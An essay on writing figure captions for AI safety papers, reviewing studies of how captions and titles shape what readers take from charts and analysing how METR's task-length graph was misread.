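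The older guides also didn't have to consider social media, where people often post a figure without its caption, so readers miss any takeaway that appears only in the caption. PLOS forbids titles and captions inside the image file, and Orchestra Research forbids titles there. Authors who follow these rules can still write a few words next to the important line or bar, as Tufte recommended in 1983, and those words stay with the image.

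## Does the advice help readers, and when can it mislead them?

Most of this advice comes from experience. Researchers have tested parts of it, but mainly on students, biologists and the general public rather than on readers of AI safety papers. In their experiments, the words next to a figure often changed what people took from it. That helps when the words are right, but it also means a caption can spread an overclaim.

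### Keeping the explanation near the figure

One argument for self-contained figures comes from research on teaching materials. People learn less when a diagram is far from the text they need to understand it, which psychologists call the split-attention effect. If a diagram labels its parts only with numbers and the names are on another page, readers have to remember each number while they look for the name. *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2018) pooled earlier experiments and found support for the effect.

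The advice probably matters less for simple figures, such as a two-bar chart. For simple material, the measured benefit of placing text next to the figure is small (about 0.28 standard deviations) and could be due to chance. Zhang (2024), in a paper on the size of instructional materials, notes that several recent studies also failed to replicate the effect. The usual explanation for the effect is that searching for the text uses up mental effort, but most studies that measured effort didn't confirm this. In *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) call the reason for the effect unclear.

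This research supports putting the explanation close to the figure, which could mean either a full caption or Tufte's labels on the plot. It doesn't show whether a caption can replace the rest of the paper.

Yu, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) tested that more directly in *Are figure legends sufficient?* They recruited 20 biomedical PhD students and postdocs, 16 of whom finished. Each person saw five figures from published articles, first with only the caption, then with the title and abstract added, and finally with the full article. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 10 and summarised the figure's purpose, methods, results and conclusions. The average rating rose from 5.8 with the caption alone to 7.4 with the title and abstract and 8.2 with the full article.

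Two biologists then checked the summaries for phrases that indicated missing information, such as "don't know" and "hard to say". The table shows how often each part of the summary contained no such phrases.

| Part of the summary | Caption only | Caption, title and abstract | Full article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 57% | 92% | 97% |
| Methods | 61% | 76% | 91% |
| Results | 49% | 76% | 89% |
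| Conclusions | 32% | 73% | 86% |

People given only the caption could state the conclusions about a third of the time. A takeaway caption is supposed to supply those missing conclusions. But adding the title and abstract closed three-quarters of the gap in understanding between the caption and the full article for conclusions, and only half of it for methods. Perez's typical reader has already read the abstract, so they may need to learn how the team measured sycophancy more than that it fell. Someone who comes across the figure on social media needs both the method and the result.

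The study has serious limits. Everyone saw the caption first, so some of the improvement could have come from spending longer with the figure. Yu and colleagues also relied on people to report what they didn't understand, so anyone who confidently misunderstood a figure would have been counted as understanding it completely. Finally, they used the articles' existing captions, so the results show that ordinary biomedical captions often aren't enough, but not how much a better caption would help.

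### What readers take from a chart and its caption

In *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*, Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021) asked 219 people to mark the most eye-catching features of 43 line charts, such as peaks and steep rises. They showed each of 2,168 other people one of the charts, with either no caption or one of nine captions. They then removed the chart and any caption, and asked these people to list their takeaways.

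A caption for a chart of mortgage rates from 1970 to 2018, for example, could just name the data, or it could point out the peak of 18.45% in 1981 or a slight rise between 1997 and 1999.

Captions that only named the data had no detectable effect on the takeaways people reported, compared with no caption. This is the best evidence here against captions like "Sycophancy rate before and after training". It is less relevant to captions that explain how to read a figure, because the charts already had labelled axes, and Kim and colleagues measured which features people reported, not whether they understood what the numbers meant.

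People were usually more likely to report a chart feature when the caption pointed it out. The exception was the most prominent feature of the real-world charts. The increase there was too small to rule out chance, probably because many people noticed that feature anyway.

But when a caption described a minor feature, people were more likely to report the chart's most prominent feature than the one in the caption. Suppose a graph of sycophancy during training drops steeply and then rises slowly at the end. If the paper is about the rise, describing it in the caption probably won't be enough to make readers notice it. The authors should also mark the rise on the plot or zoom in on it, without hiding the earlier drop. Nanda's advice to draw the important line dark and the others pale makes sense for the same reason.

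Captions influenced readers more when they added outside information, such as that runaway inflation caused the 1981 peak. This is a little worrying because Kim and colleagues had made up the data for 27 of the 43 charts and written plausible explanations to go with them. The explanations couldn't be true of invented data, but they still made readers more likely to report the feature in the caption.

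### When the words overclaim

The influence of a slanted title is clearer in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, where Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) showed 104 Americans two charts, each containing evidence for two opposing views. One chart showed that the US military budget had risen in constant dollars but fallen as a percentage of GDP. Some people saw an accurate title about the rise, and others saw an accurate title about the fall.

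People later wrote down each chart's main message from memory. About half of the messages took neither side, but of the 101 that took a side, 77 matched the title. Even so, at least 80% of people called the information neutral, often because it was "just" statistics. A third couldn't remember either title, although many of them had already given a title's content as the chart's message. The titles had no detectable effect on people's opinions about the policies.

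Because every chart had a slanted title, we can't tell how people would have read the charts without one. But an accurate sentence can clearly mislead if it describes only half of a figure. In a safety paper, the caption "Our defence blocks 95% of attacks" could be true of a chart that also shows the model refusing a third of harmless requests.

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) tested stronger mismatches between title and chart in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*. For 100 people, they greyed out the side of the chart that the title described and emphasised the other side. For another 100, they removed the title's side altogether, so a title about the budget falling as a percentage of GDP might appear above a chart that showed only its rise in dollars.

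| Chart | Recalled only the topic | Recalled the title's message | Recalled the chart's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title's side greyed out | 105 | 68 | 27 |
| Title's side removed | 93 | 64 | 41 |

Titles had less influence than in the 2018 experiment, but people still recalled the title's message more often than the chart's, even when the chart contained no evidence for it. Between 72% and 87% of people called the information neutral, depending on the chart and condition. When the chart omitted the side that the title supported, people still rated the title as appropriate in 60% of responses.

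This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who found that readers followed the chart over the caption when the caption described something minor. The results may differ because many of Kim's charts had an obvious peak or trend, while the refugee and budget charts were harder to sum up. People may rely more on the words when the picture has no obvious message. If so, the caption of a crowded figure with five models and six benchmarks strongly influences what readers conclude.

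This strengthens the case for keeping "the model becomes more honest" out of the sycophancy caption. Readers who see that claim above a chart of agreement rates may remember the chart as being about honesty, which nobody measured. The participants were members of the public looking at political charts, and researchers are probably better at spotting a gap between a claim and its evidence. But a researcher who skims Figure 1 for half a minute gives it less attention than participants in the 2018 experiment, who had to look at each chart for at least 30 seconds and then answer factual questions about it.

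Talking Charts' *Frame with care*, a set of guidelines based partly on interviews about climate charts, reports that lay viewers sometimes found sensational titles manipulative. But several misunderstood charts that had no clear message, or gave up on interpreting them. A modest takeaway seems better than a sensational title or no clear message.

### How good are the captions in real papers?

The SciCap project, led by Ting-Hao Huang at Penn State, studies captions from preprints, including many in computer science and machine learning, so it is closer to AI safety papers than the other research here. Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) review the project in *Five Years of SciCap*. In a small evaluation from 2023, PhD students rated more than half of the author-written captions unhelpful.

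When judging captions, undergraduates cared more about clear takeaways, while PhD students cared more about precise numbers and technical detail. This suggests that experts want more than a takeaway. The invented sycophancy caption is meant to serve both groups by giving the takeaway in one sentence, followed by sample sizes and error bars. But these findings are about preferences, and people don't always understand a figure better when they like its caption more.

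Authors can now use AI to help write captions. In a large evaluation of captions from the project's 2023 competition, professional editors preferred those by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to the authors' own. Length may partly explain such preferences. In the 2024 competition, AI captions beat the authors' when the AI captions were mostly longer, but lost when the systems had to keep them short.

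The editors' preference also doesn't show that the AI captions were correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many captioning projects, including their own, didn't fully check captions against the figures. One of their early systems wrote surprisingly good captions without seeing the figures, by summarising the paragraphs that mentioned them. If those paragraphs overstate a result, such a system would repeat the overstatement in the caption.

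*Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing* (2025) reports on 18 researchers who rewrote captions from their own recent papers. Each received the paper without its original caption, along with three AI-generated captions. They usually began by copying or adapting one of these, and they preferred long, detailed drafts. The AI captions helped more with statistical charts than with conceptual figures. Figure 1 is often a conceptual diagram, as in Perez's red-teaming paper, so authors may get the least help with the caption that most readers see.

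None of these studies compares takeaway captions with descriptive ones in machine learning papers and measures comprehension, citations or acceptance. The closest comparison is Forbes's single pair of captions, from the rejected and accepted versions of one paper. Researchers could test comprehension without much difficulty by giving people the same figure with one of two captions, chosen at random, and asking them what the figure shows and what it leaves open.

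### METR's graph of task lengths

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a graph that reached far more people than read the paper. For that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. The easiest tasks, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. Others, such as speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold, took hours.

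They estimated how long skilled people need for each task and tested 13 AI models on them. Then they fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon because the chance of success is 50% when t = h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, h was about 50 minutes.

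The graph plots each model's horizon against its release date, and the horizons double about every seven months. The caption follows most of Nanda's advice. It opens with the takeaway, defines task length by how long human professionals take, gives the 50% success rate and explains the shading. It also addresses an obvious objection by stating that the forecast would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of 10. The arithmetic supports this, since a factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each would move the forecast by less than two years.

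Readers still misunderstood the graph in several ways. Many thought it showed how long an AI can work by itself. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and that models usually finish much faster than people. METR also answers "No" to whether the horizon is how long an AI can work by itself on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

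The original caption may have contributed to this mistake. It says only in brackets that the times are how long the tasks take people, and it ends by predicting agents that can "independently complete" tasks that take people days or weeks. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that agents will work alone for weeks. The words "not how long the AI works" would have made the caption clearer.

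Other readers applied the graph to every kind of work. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, quotes a tweet predicting that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take longer than an hour. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says many people read the paper as a forecast that AI would be ready to automate much of the economy within five years.

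The word "software" appears in the caption only in the last sentence, which gives the forecast. METR also left the word out of the conclusion to its announcement, where it said that AI systems would be able to carry out "month-long projects" by the end of the decade if the trend continued. The paper's abstract stated the forecast more carefully, making it conditional on the results generalising to real software work.

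The missing word can mislead readers a lot about the level of the line, but less about its slope. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for computer tasks that require looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but grew at similar rates. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. So readers who expected fast progress in other domains had a better case than those who thought AI could already do an hour of any office work.

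A model with a 50-minute horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can be trusted with any 50-minute task. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long, which here would be about ten minutes. METR says that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

People also read too much into the exact scores. In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, but only 14 of the tasks were in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. A 50% success rate on 14 tasks has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, by the formula Chua and Hughes use for slides. The curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, but the horizon estimates were still imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour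 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* also described a correction that lowered recent models' time-horizon scores by up to 20%. The long-run trend is much more reliable than any one score because it covers horizons from seconds to hours, which is a good reason for the takeaway to describe the trend.

A caption that anticipated these mistakes could have been:

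> AI models are completing longer software and research tasks. The length of task they complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. We tested 13 models on 170 self-contained tasks, only 14 of which take people between one and four hours. Shading shows the 95% confidence interval. At 80% reliability, the tasks are about five times shorter. Results for other kinds of work may be very different.

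The caption might have helped people who opened the paper. But Marcus reports that it was METR's tweet that spread widely, and most people who saw the graph there probably never saw the caption. METR's Sydney Von Arx told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph", as quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson.

For those readers, "Software and research tasks" could go in large type above the line, and the vertical axis could read "Time a skilled person needs for tasks the AI completes half the time". This label is long, but it rules out three of the mistakes even if someone crops out the caption.
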